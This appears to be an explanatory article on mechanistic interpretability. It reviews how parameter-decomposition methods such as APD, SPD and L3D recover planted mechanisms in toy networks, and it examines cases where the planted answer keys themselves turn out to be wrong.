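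Suppose each column of W has length 1.2 and each bias is −0.44. If only feature 1 is on, with value 1, the hidden vector equals column 1. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every column, which gives about 1.44 for feature 1, 0.44 for its two neighbours on the pentagon, and −1.16 for the other two. After the bias and the ReLU, the output is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest, which is correct. If we set the other four columns of W to zero, the output stays the same, so the network needs only column 1 on this input.

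For this reason, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) defines mechanism c as the matrix that equals W in column c and is zero elsewhere. These matrices add up to W, and the network needs only one of them per active feature. Each also has rank one, meaning it reads from a single input direction and writes to a single output direction, so it is as simple as a nonzero matrix can be. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting up a matrix, couldn't find them because it returns at most as many components as the length of the matrix's shorter side, which would give two here instead of five.

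The designer chooses the features, but the answer key consists of the columns that training produced. If the network had dropped a feature, that feature's column would be close to zero, so the key wouldn't include it as a mechanism.

### Attribution-based decomposition

The method that Braun and colleagues tested, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), begins with a chosen number of components P_1, P_2, …, P_C. Each is as large as the network's full set of weights. Training adjusts them to reduce three losses:

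L_sum = MSE( original weights, P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C )

L_few = D( original output, output with only the active components )

L_simple = sum over active components of ( |λ_1|^p + |λ_2|^p + … )

MSE is the mean squared error, and D is any measure of the distance between two outputs.

The sum loss makes the components add up to the original network, so the method can't produce a different network with the same behaviour.

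For the second loss, APD uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on each input. It treats the components with the highest estimates as active, up to a total that the user sets for each batch, and runs the network with only those. Training then pushes the result towards the original output. Braun and colleagues sometimes also match some of the hidden activations, since otherwise the components might produce the right output by a different computation.

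The third loss uses the singular values λ of each component's matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. A rank-one matrix has a single nonzero singular value. Because p is between 0 and 1, the loss is lower when a component's strength is concentrated in fewer directions. With p = 0.5, for example, one singular value of 1 contributes 1 to the loss, while two of 0.5 contribute 1.41.

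The mean max cosine similarity between the planted columns and the components was 0.998 on the network with five features and two hidden dimensions, and 0.996 on the network with 40 features and 10 hidden dimensions. The second result is much better evidence of recovery, because random directions in a plane also score close to 1. Among 40 random directions in 10 dimensions, the closest to a given column typically has a similarity of only about 0.6.

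The lengths were less accurate, with the matched components averaging 89% of the planted column's length in the smaller network and 94% in the larger one. Since the components added up to W, the missing part of each column must have been in other components.

Braun and colleagues suspect that interference between features contributes to this shrinkage. In the pentagon, for example, if features 1 and 3, which aren't neighbours, are both on with value 1, the network outputs 0 for both and 0.45 for feature 2. This is wrong, but APD has to reproduce it. Keeping only columns 1 and 3 gives 0 for feature 2, so the components can reduce the loss by absorbing a little of column 2. The simplicity loss also encourages shrinkage because it favours smaller singular values.

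APD was also brittle. Braun and colleagues got these results on the five-feature network only by computing the gradients on the decomposed network instead of the original. This change didn't help in other settings. They often had to tune APD extensively to find the correct solution, though less so on the larger toy models.

### More functions than neurons

In the toy model of superposition, the network only has to store features and read them out again. To test APD on a network that computes something, Braun and colleagues trained an MLP with a residual stream to calculate, for each of 100 features,

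y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i)

The target output for each feature is x_i + ReLU(x_i), so an input of 0.6 should give 1.2, and an input of −0.6 should give −0.6. The residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, and a fixed random matrix assigns each feature a direction in it. Since the stream already carries x_i to the output, the MLP only has to compute the 100 ReLU terms, which it does with 50 neurons.

A network could give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network achieved a lower loss than this by using several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions. However, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) attributes the advantage to an unintended quirk of the set-up.

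The planted mechanisms are the 100 functions. To see which neurons carry function i, Braun and colleagues multiply how strongly each neuron reads from input i by how strongly its output affects output i. They then check whether a single component of the decomposition uses the same neurons with the same strengths.

The method mostly recovered the planted mechanisms. It started with 130 components, because some "die" during training and never become active again, and it found a component for each of the 100 functions. Ablating a random half of the components changed the output only slightly when the components for the active inputs were spared, but raised the error sharply when they were ablated too.

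However, some components also carried part of a second function. Ablating one of these raised the error whenever its second feature was active. Shrinkage appeared again, largely because APD had to select a fixed number of active components. When a batch contained fewer active features than that number, APD tended to spread one function over several components.

Braun and colleagues then divided the 50 neurons between two successive MLP layers, so that a function could use neurons in both. APD still found components that spanned the two layers and matched individual functions, but more of them mixed two functions. Its simplicity loss sums ranks across layers, so it penalizes a mechanism spread over two layers more than the same mechanism in one. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how a network divides its work between layers, but they don't have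 one yet.

### Random masks instead of a fixed number

APD requires many parameters because each component is full-size. The two MLP matrices in the ReLU network contain 100,000 weights, so 130 components contain 13 million. The user also has to know roughly how many components each input needs. Bushnaq and colleagues, a team that includes three of APD's developers, designed Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) to remove both problems.

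SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ u_1·v_1ᵀ + u_2·v_2ᵀ + … + u_C·v_Cᵀ

Piece c measures how much of direction v_c is in the layer's input and writes that amount of u_c to the output. In the ReLU network, each piece consists of 1,050 numbers. All the pieces are already as simple as possible, so SPD drops the simplicity loss, which had contributed to shrinkage.

For every input, a very small network attached to each piece predicts the piece's causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1. If g = 1, the network needs the piece in full. If g = 0, it should be possible to remove any fraction of it without changing the output. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each piece by a random mask,

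m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, one with an importance of 0.95 can lose up to 5%, and one with an importance of 0 ends up anywhere from fully removed to fully present. One loss compares the masked network's output with the original output. Another does the same while masking one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. A penalty on g pushes as many importances as possible towards zero. SPD also keeps APD's requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights.

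The random masks make the test stricter. A bad decomposition could contain two spare components that are exact opposites, so their effects cancel. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, and so does keeping both. APD runs the network with all the inactive components removed, so it wouldn't detect the problem. But if a random mask keeps 80% of one component and 30% of the other, the output changes.

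Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on the same toy models. They also added a version of the toy model of superposition with an identity matrix in the middle, which passes the hidden vector on unchanged:

| Toy model | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
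| 5 in 2, with hidden identity | not recovered | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with hidden identity | not recovered | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

Direction is the mean max cosine similarity, and length is the matched component's length relative to the planted column's. For the small networks, the length ratio is more convincing, because a tiny leftover component could match a planted column's direction by luck, but not its length. In one run, five of the 20 components each matched a planted column, and the other 15 had almost no weight.

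SPD was also less sensitive to its settings than APD. One reason Bushnaq and colleagues give is that training can correct an inactive piece. In APD, a component outside the selected group gets no gradient from the loss that compares outputs, so it can't easily recover from being wrongly left out. SPD's random masks almost always leave inactive pieces partly on, so those pieces keep getting a gradient. The penalty on importance still needs tuning, as the ReLU network showed. Any penalty above zero would make the desired answer the best one if there were no numerical noise and inactive mechanisms had exactly no effect. In superposition the second condition fails, because inactive features interfere slightly with the active ones.

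SPD found one piece per function in the input weights of the ReLU network. It also worked on versions that spread the neurons over two or three layers, while APD had struggled beyond two. But the results on these deeper networks depended on the random seed. In the two-layer network, the pieces also tended to slightly overstate the neurons' contributions, which Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't explain.

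### Mechanisms that need several directions

The identity matrix tests whether a method splits a mechanism that should stay whole. A layer that only copies its input does the same thing for every feature, but a method might still return one piece per feature. Sparse autoencoders are prone to this kind of splitting because a larger dictionary often yields finer features, even if the network treats them alike.

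With two hidden dimensions, SPD split the identity matrix into two pieces that were active on every input, not five. Two is the minimum because the identity has rank two and each piece has rank one. Five rank-one pieces that each copy one feature's hidden vector exactly can't add up to the identity. Each has a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) of 1, so their total trace is 5, while the two-dimensional identity has a trace of 2. A decomposition could make up the difference with an extra piece that is never needed, but random masks would sometimes switch that piece partly on and change the output.

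APD split the ReLU network's output weights into about 100 components, one for each function, while SPD split them into 50 pieces that were active together whichever function the network was computing. Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted the 50 pieces as a single mechanism of rank 50 that writes all the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. They concluded that the APD result was wrong and attributed the error to a badly chosen number of active components.

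SPD reproduced the network's computation more cleanly than APD, and its pieces for the input weights didn't mix in second functions as APD's components had. When its importance penalty was too high, SPD also split the output weights by function, but its reconstruction error rose. The trace argument also suggests that the output weights can't be split this way without error. No nonlinear step follows them to filter out a piece's unwanted effects. If each piece reads from one direction and reproduces its function's output in full, 100 of them can't add up to a matrix of rank 50.

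But this wasn't a test of recovery, because the correct decomposition of the output weights wasn't known beforehand. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure whether those weights held 100 mechanisms or one, and settled on one after seeing SPD's result. For the input weights, however, they had predicted one piece per function in advance.

### Do the toy results say anything about output weights?

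When Bushnaq and colleagues presented SPD on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that the ReLU network's decomposition reveals very little. SPD shows that the input weights read 100 particular directions, but those directions barely interfere in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The commenter was more interested in how the output weights turn 50 neurons back into 100 separate answers. SPD returned the whole output matrix, whereas the commenter had hoped for separate pieces that carry each function's result back to the stream.

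A member of the team replied that networks probably can't do that well. In a network with a residual stream, using the output weights as one linear map is often about the best option, because most alternatives add a lot of noise for little benefit. If the network uses the matrix that way, the decomposition should reflect that. The 100 directions in the input weights are random, so they overlap slightly.

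The reply makes SPD's answer plausible for this network, but the test is no stronger, because a method that always returned the output matrix whole would also be right here. Another point in the discussion weakens the result for the input weights too. Any 100 linearly independent directions (none is a combination of the others) can be read off without interference. So for any set of input weights, however the network uses its neurons, there are 100 rank-one pieces that each respond to exactly one feature. SPD did find these pieces without merging or splitting them, which APD sometimes failed to do, but the network's design guaranteed that they existed.

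The same is true of the columns in the toy model of superposition, because each input feature has its own entry in x. That model's second matrix is harder to decompose because it has to read five overlapping directions from a plane. A later study of the version with the identity matrix also reports one piece per feature in the second matrix. The ReLU after the second matrix filters out the interference, so five pieces can work there, while the identity matrix allows only two.

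None of SPD's toy models had a matrix with more mechanisms than the larger of its two dimensions. The team member agreed that the toy models don't demonstrate this case directly, though a very preliminary result on a small language model suggested that SPD could handle it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the same group's successor to SPD for language models, allows more pieces than rows or columns to cover this case. The team member also conceded that the ReLU network was a worse testbed than they had hoped, because of doubts about how it achieves its low loss.

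### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a third method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D). Like QDG, which clusters examples by their gradients, L3D starts from one gradient per example. But it represents each gradient as a combination of a few directions in weight space, called subnetworks, so an example can use several mechanisms.

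1. For each example, choose another example at random and use the network's output on it as a reference.
2. Compute the gradient of the distance between the two outputs with respect to the weights.
3. Apply a learned matrix that turns the gradient into one number per subnetwork.
4. Keep the largest numbers in the batch, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. Chrisman and colleagues kept 10%.
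5. Apply a second learned matrix to rebuild the gradient from the numbers that remain.

Training minimises the error of the rebuilt gradient relative to the size of the original. Because signs don't matter in step 4, two examples that push the same weights in opposite directions can share a subnetwork. Under QDG, an odd and an even example of one parity subtask would look unrelated because they push the weights in opposite directions.

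L3D doesn't require the subnetworks to add up to the network's weights. A mechanism it missed would therefore show up only as reconstruction error, which can also have other causes.

On the five-feature toy model of superposition, L3D found five subnetworks, one for each feature, with encoding directions nearly parallel to the planted ones. But the reconstruction error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are active at once.

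Chrisman and colleagues consider this network too easy because each weight in it belongs to only one mechanism. They therefore trained a similar network to output a fixed random mixture of its inputs, y = Ax, with 10 inputs, 5 hidden dimensions and 10 outputs. In this network, a weight that leads to one output is used for several inputs. L3D found ten subnetworks, each corresponding strongly to one input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%. Chrisman and colleagues also used the subnetworks to estimate the entries of A, and the estimates explained 92% of the variance in the true values (r² = 0.92). This is a stronger check than matching directions, since the designer chose the entries of A before training.

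The L3D test of higher-rank mechanisms used 30 inputs in six groups of five. The inputs in a group were always on or off together, so the expected result was one rank-five subnetwork per group. L3D had room for eight subnetworks and found the six groups, leaving two unused. But rank-one subnetworks reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones, so a researcher couldn't have inferred the planted rank from the reconstruction error. Whether five inputs that never occur separately are one mechanism or five is also partly a matter of definition, because no training example separates them.

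The hardest toy network that Chrisman and colleagues tested computes x_i² for five inputs, using four hidden layers of ten neurons each. With five subnetworks, L3D found one for each function, but the reconstruction error was 32%. Much of this error probably comes from keeping only 10% of subnetworks active, which with five subnetworks averages half a subnetwork per example. They used the same 10% for all the toy models, even where it was clearly too low.

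With only three subnetworks on this model, L3D recovered three of the five functions and left out the other two without merging any. With 10 or 15, the subnetworks still specialised in single functions, and a few more went unused. This is useful when the user doesn't know how many mechanisms to expect, although five functions is a small number to test it on.

A gradient describes only how the outputs change near the network's current weights. To test the subnetworks farther from those weights, Chrisman and colleagues moved the weights along one subnetwork at a time and measured how the outputs changed. On the x² network, a moderate move mainly changed that subnetwork's output. A larger move began to change the other outputs too, though still much less.

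The papers that introduced APD, SPD and L3D don't report results on multitask sparse parity, so they don't show how well the methods would work with hundreds of skills whose frequencies follow a power law.

### A transformer that looks back for a token

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extends SPD to transformers. The original version calculates the importance of a piece at each position from the activation at that position alone. In a sentence with the word "bank" twice, it might therefore give a piece the same importance at both occurrences, even if only the second one matters for the prediction. Christensen and Smith added a small attention network so that the importance of a piece at one position can depend on the other tokens.

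They tested it on a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Each input sequence contains random tokens and two copies of a special marker, one at a random place and one at the end. The network has to predict the token that followed the first marker. For the sequence 7, 3, marker, 9, 4, marker, the answer is 9.

A network with this architecture should solve the task in two steps. In the first layer, the 9 attends to the token before it and records that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the token with that record and copies its identity. This pattern is called an induction head.

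The table shows how many pieces of the query, key and value weights were active on average at each position:

| Weights | First marker | Token after it | Final marker | Other tokens | Different pieces in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 queries | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Layer 1 keys | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Layer 1 values | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 queries | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
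| Layer 2 keys | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 values | 0 | 5.05 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The active pieces are almost exactly where the two-step account predicts. Christensen and Smith think the second layer's values need more than one piece because they must carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, which is too much for a single direction. The table doesn't settle how many mechanisms the 11 pieces make up. About five are active at a time, so they may not form one mechanism that is always used as a whole, but counting 11 mechanisms would also be hard to defend, since all the pieces do the same job for different tokens.

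The decomposed network reproduced the second layer's attention patterns much better than the first layer's, with KL divergences of 0.002 and 0.385 respectively. The first-layer mismatch may be harmless, because the decomposition was trained only on the final prediction, which doesn't depend on what most positions attend to in the first layer.

As in the ReLU network, the evidence that the answer is right comes from knowing what the task requires, not from having set the weights by hand. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that the ground truth is difficult to establish even for toy transformers, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations.

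### Recovering only some of the mechanisms

Explaining one behaviour may not require decomposing the whole network. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the mechanisms used on a chosen set of inputs and leave the rest of the weights in a catch-all component. On the chosen inputs, training ablates the catch-all and the inactive components by whichever amounts do the most damage, instead of random amounts, so the active components have to produce the output alone. On all other inputs, the catch-all stays fully on.

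On the ReLU network with 100 functions, a decomposition targeting three chosen inputs recovered exactly three mechanisms in the input weights, and these stayed inactive on the other inputs. It took about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full decomposition, and as few as five slots for pieces were enough.

The recovered mechanism depends on the inputs, even when the planted mechanism doesn't change. In the five-feature network with the identity matrix, choosing a single feature returned only the rank-one piece of the identity that carries that feature. Choosing three features returned the full rank-two matrix. Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the network without the catch-all component, using one feature as the only input. The pieces were correct for that feature and arbitrary for the others.

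They also warn that a score that matches pieces one by one can penalise a correct decomposition. When a mechanism has a rank above one, its pieces only have to add up to the right matrix, so two runs with different random seeds can return different pieces that are equally correct. Scoring them fairly requires grouping the pieces first.

### When the network has a spare copy

All these methods look for the smallest set of components that reproduces the output. If two mechanisms in a network do the same job, either one is enough, so the penalty on active components favours listing one and treating the other as inactive. Ablating the unlisted mechanism, by random or worst-case amounts, doesn't reveal the mistake because the listed one still produces the output.

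Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small transformer to test this. Its input is a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign, and it has to output the same number. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a final projection. During training, the researchers randomly switched off each attention layer 40% of the time, but never both at once, so each layer had to learn to copy on its own. The final projection was always on and had no substitute.

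To look for missing copies, they removed one recovered piece at a time and measured the change in the output in two settings:

- in the full network, where a hidden duplicate could take over
- in a reduced network that kept only the active pieces

If removing a piece has little effect in the full network but a large effect in the reduced one, something outside the listed pieces must be compensating. A piece was flagged if removing it raised the KL divergence from the original output by less than 0.1 in the full network and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

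Many of the attention pieces met this condition, so the decomposition had left their duplicates in the catch-all component. We know the duplicates existed because the designers forced the network to learn the task twice. However, the result doesn't give a recovery rate, since the test only works for pieces whose removal has almost no effect on the full network but a measurable effect on the reduced one.

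The failure may be worse in a targeted decomposition, where the catch-all absorbs whatever the method leaves out. In a full decomposition, the pieces must add up to the original weights, so the duplicate has to appear among them, but the method may mark it as inactive on inputs where it could perform the skill. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that nobody has yet addressed the problem for full decompositions either. The problem matters most when someone wants to delete a skill, since the network could still perform it if only the listed copy were removed.

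## Does the network really contain the mechanisms that were planted?

A network doesn't always contain the mechanisms its designer planted. Planting skills in the data fixes what the network has to compute, but training determines how it does so. The designer's list can therefore describe the task correctly but misdescribe the network's mechanisms. This happened with one of the main testbeds for parameter decomposition, a 50-neuron network that Braun and colleagues trained to compute 100 ReLU functions.

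### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

The target for feature i is x_i + ReLU(x_i), and the residual stream seems to supply the x_i. Computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest would give an average loss of 0.083 per feature. The trained network's loss was about 0.06, and it responded to all 100 features about equally, so it seemed to compute in superposition.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, researchers traced this advantage to the residual stream. Each feature i enters the stream along a random direction w_i of length 1. The network reads feature i back out by taking the dot product of the stream with w_i, which gives x_i plus a small amount of every other feature, because random directions are only nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap w_i·w_j is about 0.03. To reach the target, the neurons therefore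 have to output

ReLU(x_i) + M_i1·x_1 + M_i2·x_2 + …

where M_ij = −w_i·w_j for two different features and M_ii = 0. Suppose only feature 2 is on, with value 1, and its direction overlaps with feature 1's by 0.03. The stream then adds 0.03 to output 1, and the neurons should subtract it. Nobody had planted this extra task, which mixes the features according to the matrix M.

An extra task ought to raise the loss, but here it lowered it. The researchers showed this by training a plain MLP directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, so that they could change M and nothing else:

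- With M set to match the random directions, the MLP reproduced the original results. A random symmetric matrix gave almost the same losses.
- With M set to zero, the MLP did no better on sparse inputs than a network that ignores half the functions.
- As the entries of M grew from zero, the loss fell until their typical size was about 0.03, then rose again. By coincidence, the overlaps in the original network are about that size.
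- When the researchers trained an MLP with M and then continued training without it, the loss immediately went back to the level of ignoring half the functions.

The last experiment rules out defending the original claim on the grounds that the mixing only helped training find a solution that would work without the mixing.

Mixing probably helps because 50 neurons can handle at most 50 independent directions well. Without M, all directions matter equally, so the network has to give up half of the task. M makes some directions matter more, and the network can use its neurons for those. The trained neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 or so directions in which M adds to the required output, which is consistent with this explanation.

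The researchers also calculated a set of weights from M alone, without training. These weights had a loss below 0.083 at some sizes of M, but they didn't match the trained network's loss and were less sparse. So the source of the advantage is fairly clear, but the exact algorithm is still unknown.

### What this does to the earlier recovery claims

Braun and colleagues, and later Bushnaq and colleagues, reported that their decomposition methods recovered one component per function from this network's input weights. Those components are probably real in one sense, since each reads one of the 100 inputs and the network treats all the inputs alike. But the results no longer show that the methods can decompose a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, which was the reason for building it.

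Both teams checked their components by looking only at how the neurons connect each input to its own output. This couldn't have exposed the problem, because mixing acts through the connections to the other outputs. In the re-analysis, the strengths of those connections closely tracked the entries of M.

In 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey still validated their targeted method on this network, counting 100 mechanisms in its input weights. That count comes from decomposing the whole network. Their method returned three mechanisms for three chosen inputs, which shows that a targeted run agrees with a full one but isn't independent evidence that either is right.

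### Changing the loss to get the planted mechanism

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried to repair the testbed in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had also worked on the original network and on the re-analysis. The two removed the residual connection, so M is zero and the target is just ReLU(x). Training with the usual squared error still produced a network that learned only half the functions. They then switched to L4 loss, which uses the fourth power of the error.

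Suppose a network can either get one feature right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so the usual squared-error loss favours neglecting a feature. The fourth powers of the errors add up to 1 and 0.82, so L4 loss favours handling both.

Training with L4 loss produced a network that learned all 100 functions about equally well. Its loss was about 1/28 of what a network that ignores half the functions would have. Every other exponent above 2 that was tested had a similar effect.

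To get an answer key, they also worked out how this network operates. Each feature strongly activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The output weights detect which codeword is active. To test this, they moved the activations that feature i produces onto the codeword neurons of feature j. Output j was then the largest for every pair of features whose codewords had the same length.

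They also rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a codeword, one for all other neurons, and an overall scale for the output weights, which they calculated from the input weights. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's. Hand-designed codewords did about as well, with a ratio of 1.12, as long as they overlapped little and used all neurons equally. The particular set of neurons assigned to a feature therefore hardly matters, and an answer key should not require a specific set.

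Part of the network remains unexplained. Strong input weights vary in size within a codeword, and making them equal raises the loss. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also caution against generalising from the comparison of losses. The comparison shows that the choice of loss can determine which solution training reaches on this task, but not that computing in superposition always needs a special loss.

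Some independent evidence supports the effect of the loss. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained 400 small networks under varied conditions and measured how much features interfere when a linear rule reads them out. With squared error, the interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum, while with L4 loss it was almost exactly at the minimum. But sets of random directions came just as close to the minimum, so low interference alone doesn't show that the network learned anything.

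Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test parameter decomposition on the new network, but they report no such tests yet.

### Thousands of ANDs, one shared layer

A network can also learn every planted function without having a separate mechanism for each. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, with three on at a time. The network had to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, 4,950 functions in all, with 1,000 neurons and a linear layer that reads the answers from them.

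In the trained network, every neuron responded to every input with one of two weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. Theorists had proposed a sparse circuit for this task, in which each neuron responds to a small random subset of the inputs. In that circuit, the AND of two inputs is the average over the few neurons that respond to both.

For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four classes. Neurons in class A have the positive weight on both inputs, and those in class C have the negative weight on both. Class B1 has the negative weight only on the second input, and class B2 only on the first. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, the neurons' activations are:

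| Neurons | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Class B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four times (A − B1 − B2 + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. Any other input that is on adds noise, which the output layer reduces by averaging over many neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of this noise is proportional to s²/d for the learned circuit and s/(√d × log²m) for the sparse one, where s is the number of inputs that are on, d the number of neurons and m the number of inputs. The learned circuit is therefore more accurate when s is small. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours spreading a computation over many neurons. Even when there were enough neurons for each AND to have its own,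 training spread every AND over all the neurons.

The designer's list has 4,950 entries, but no part of the hidden layer belongs to a single entry. Only the output weights separate the answers. With different output weights, the same neurons would compute another function of two inputs, such as OR. A method that returned 4,950 separate groups of neurons would therefore match the designer's list but misdescribe the network.

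Once Newgas turned on ten or more inputs at a time, training tended to produce other solutions, particularly with few neurons. In one of these, the network's output for a pair was roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, which isn't an AND.

### Recognising famous names

A network trained on another toy task does only part of the task with the mechanism its designers had in mind. The network has to remember eight famous athletes and decide whether a first name and a last name belong together, as "Babe" and "Ruth" do.

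The designers first built a solution by hand with six neurons. Each neuron helps store the names of four athletes, and each name is spread across three neurons. A neuron fires if the first name and the last name both occur among its athletes. The network accepts a name only if the neurons' total activation exceeds 2.5, so it accepts "Peyton Manning", which activates three neurons, and rejects "Peyton Ruth", which activates only two.

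The designers then trained a network of the same size. A couple of its neurons voted in this way. Others worked in pairs, using a method the designers hadn't anticipated. Each first name gets a number, and the matching last name gets its negative. For example, Peyton might be 2, Manning −2 and Ruth −1. Peyton Manning adds up to 0, so neither neuron in the pair fires. Peyton Ruth adds up to 1, so one neuron fires and votes against the name.

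Two such neurons can check any number of names, provided that no first or last name occurs twice. The designers confirmed this by building a network that uses only the trick. It detects that a name is famous but not whose name it is. In such a network, eight planted facts share one mechanism, so a discovery method that reported eight mechanisms would be wrong.

### A replacement with low error and the wrong mechanism

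A method can return a mechanism that a network doesn't have, even when the designer knows the network exactly. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrates this with a transcoder, a second network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. Researchers replace the layer with the transcoder to make the computation easier to trace.

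Olah's original network computes the absolute value of each input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

On random sparse inputs, the transcoder recovered these two ReLU features for each input. Olah then made about 5% of the training examples identical, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder learned an extra feature that fires on this example and produces all three outputs at once. This lowers the penalty on active features, because the transcoder uses one feature for the repeated example instead of three. The outputs are still correct, but the original network processes this example the same way as any other.

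The two networks respond differently to small changes in the input. If the first input rises slightly above 1, only the first output of the original network changes, but in the transcoder the memorised feature changes all three outputs. The Jacobian is the matrix of all such responses. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two networks' Jacobians, which removed the memorised feature, although some of the remaining features didn't line up perfectly with single inputs. He describes the results as preliminary and expects that matching the Jacobians exactly wouldn't be desirable for networks with superposition.

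### How many explanations pass the usual tests?

In principle, an answer key can be correct without being the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues studied this by enumerating candidate explanations for networks small enough to search. Their main example is the six-neuron XOR network.

The first of two searches found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each subnetwork's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways that were consistent with the activations, so about 45,500 explanations passed.

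The second search started from an algorithm. The researchers took two of the 56 logical formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. A candidate placement passed if it gave the output the formula predicted whenever they swapped in activations from other inputs. Both formulas passed, with 159 successful placements in total. InterpBench's designers used the same kind of swap to train networks to follow a known program. This training ensures that the planted algorithm passes, but a different algorithm might pass too.

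When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations found by the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. These are undercounts because the researchers skipped the larger subnetworks. No network had exactly one explanation under the first search, and fewer than 2% did under the second.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for testbeds with many skills, where the network has less spare capacity. But the problem remained in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

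However, different subnetworks don't always mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia language models, using rare, common and intermediate words as the tokens to copy. The circuits had different edges, even when they were extracted with similar words. But edges found with one group of words usually worked for the others too, and in all but the smallest model, a core of shared edges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

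A method can therefore score lower on edge precision for returning an equally good version of the planted circuit. A fairer test would also check whether the method's circuit does the same job as the planted one on new inputs and under swaps. This wouldn't help with the XOR network, where the competing explanations propose different algorithms.

### Why toy answer keys are still worth having

These problems affect some answer keys less than others. In the toy model of superposition, the key is the set of columns in the trained weight matrix, so it describes what the network learned rather than what its designer intended. Bushnaq and colleagues recovered these columns almost exactly, and that result holds regardless of what the 100-function network does. A compiled transformer's key is similarly reliable, because the compiler wrote the weights.

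Small networks also let researchers discover that an answer key is wrong. Those who re-analysed the 100-function network could write it as one equation, remove one term and retrain. Nobody can do this with a language model, so a wrong account of its mechanisms could go unnoticed for much longer. The correction also led to a network whose mechanism is better understood than the original's.

Olah's transcoder shows why it helps to know for certain which mechanism a network contains. Its error was low, so only a comparison with the known mechanism could reveal that it had failed. One planted mechanism that a method gets wrong is enough to show that the method can fail. A success is weaker evidence, because a method can recover a planted mechanism for reasons that wouldn't apply to another network.

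### Checks before scoring a method

A designer can test an answer key before using it. The cases above suggest several checks, most of them cheap on a small network.

1. Measure each skill separately. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the 100 features' errors by their mean. The result was 1.00 with squared error, because the network had learned only half the features, and about 0.03 with L4 loss. An average loss would hide this difference.

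2. Include an untrained network. Shi and colleagues point to a theoretical result that suitable random MLPs already allow a linear rule to read out all pairwise ANDs approximately. Reading a planted function from the activations therefore doesn't show that training put it there, or that later layers use it.

3. Vary every part of the set-up that isn't meant to matter, such as the random directions that carry the features. If performance depends on one of these, the network may be solving a different task.

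4. Predict the result of an intervention, then carry it out. Moving activations from one codeword to another was a strong test because the proposed mechanism specified in advance which output should become the largest.

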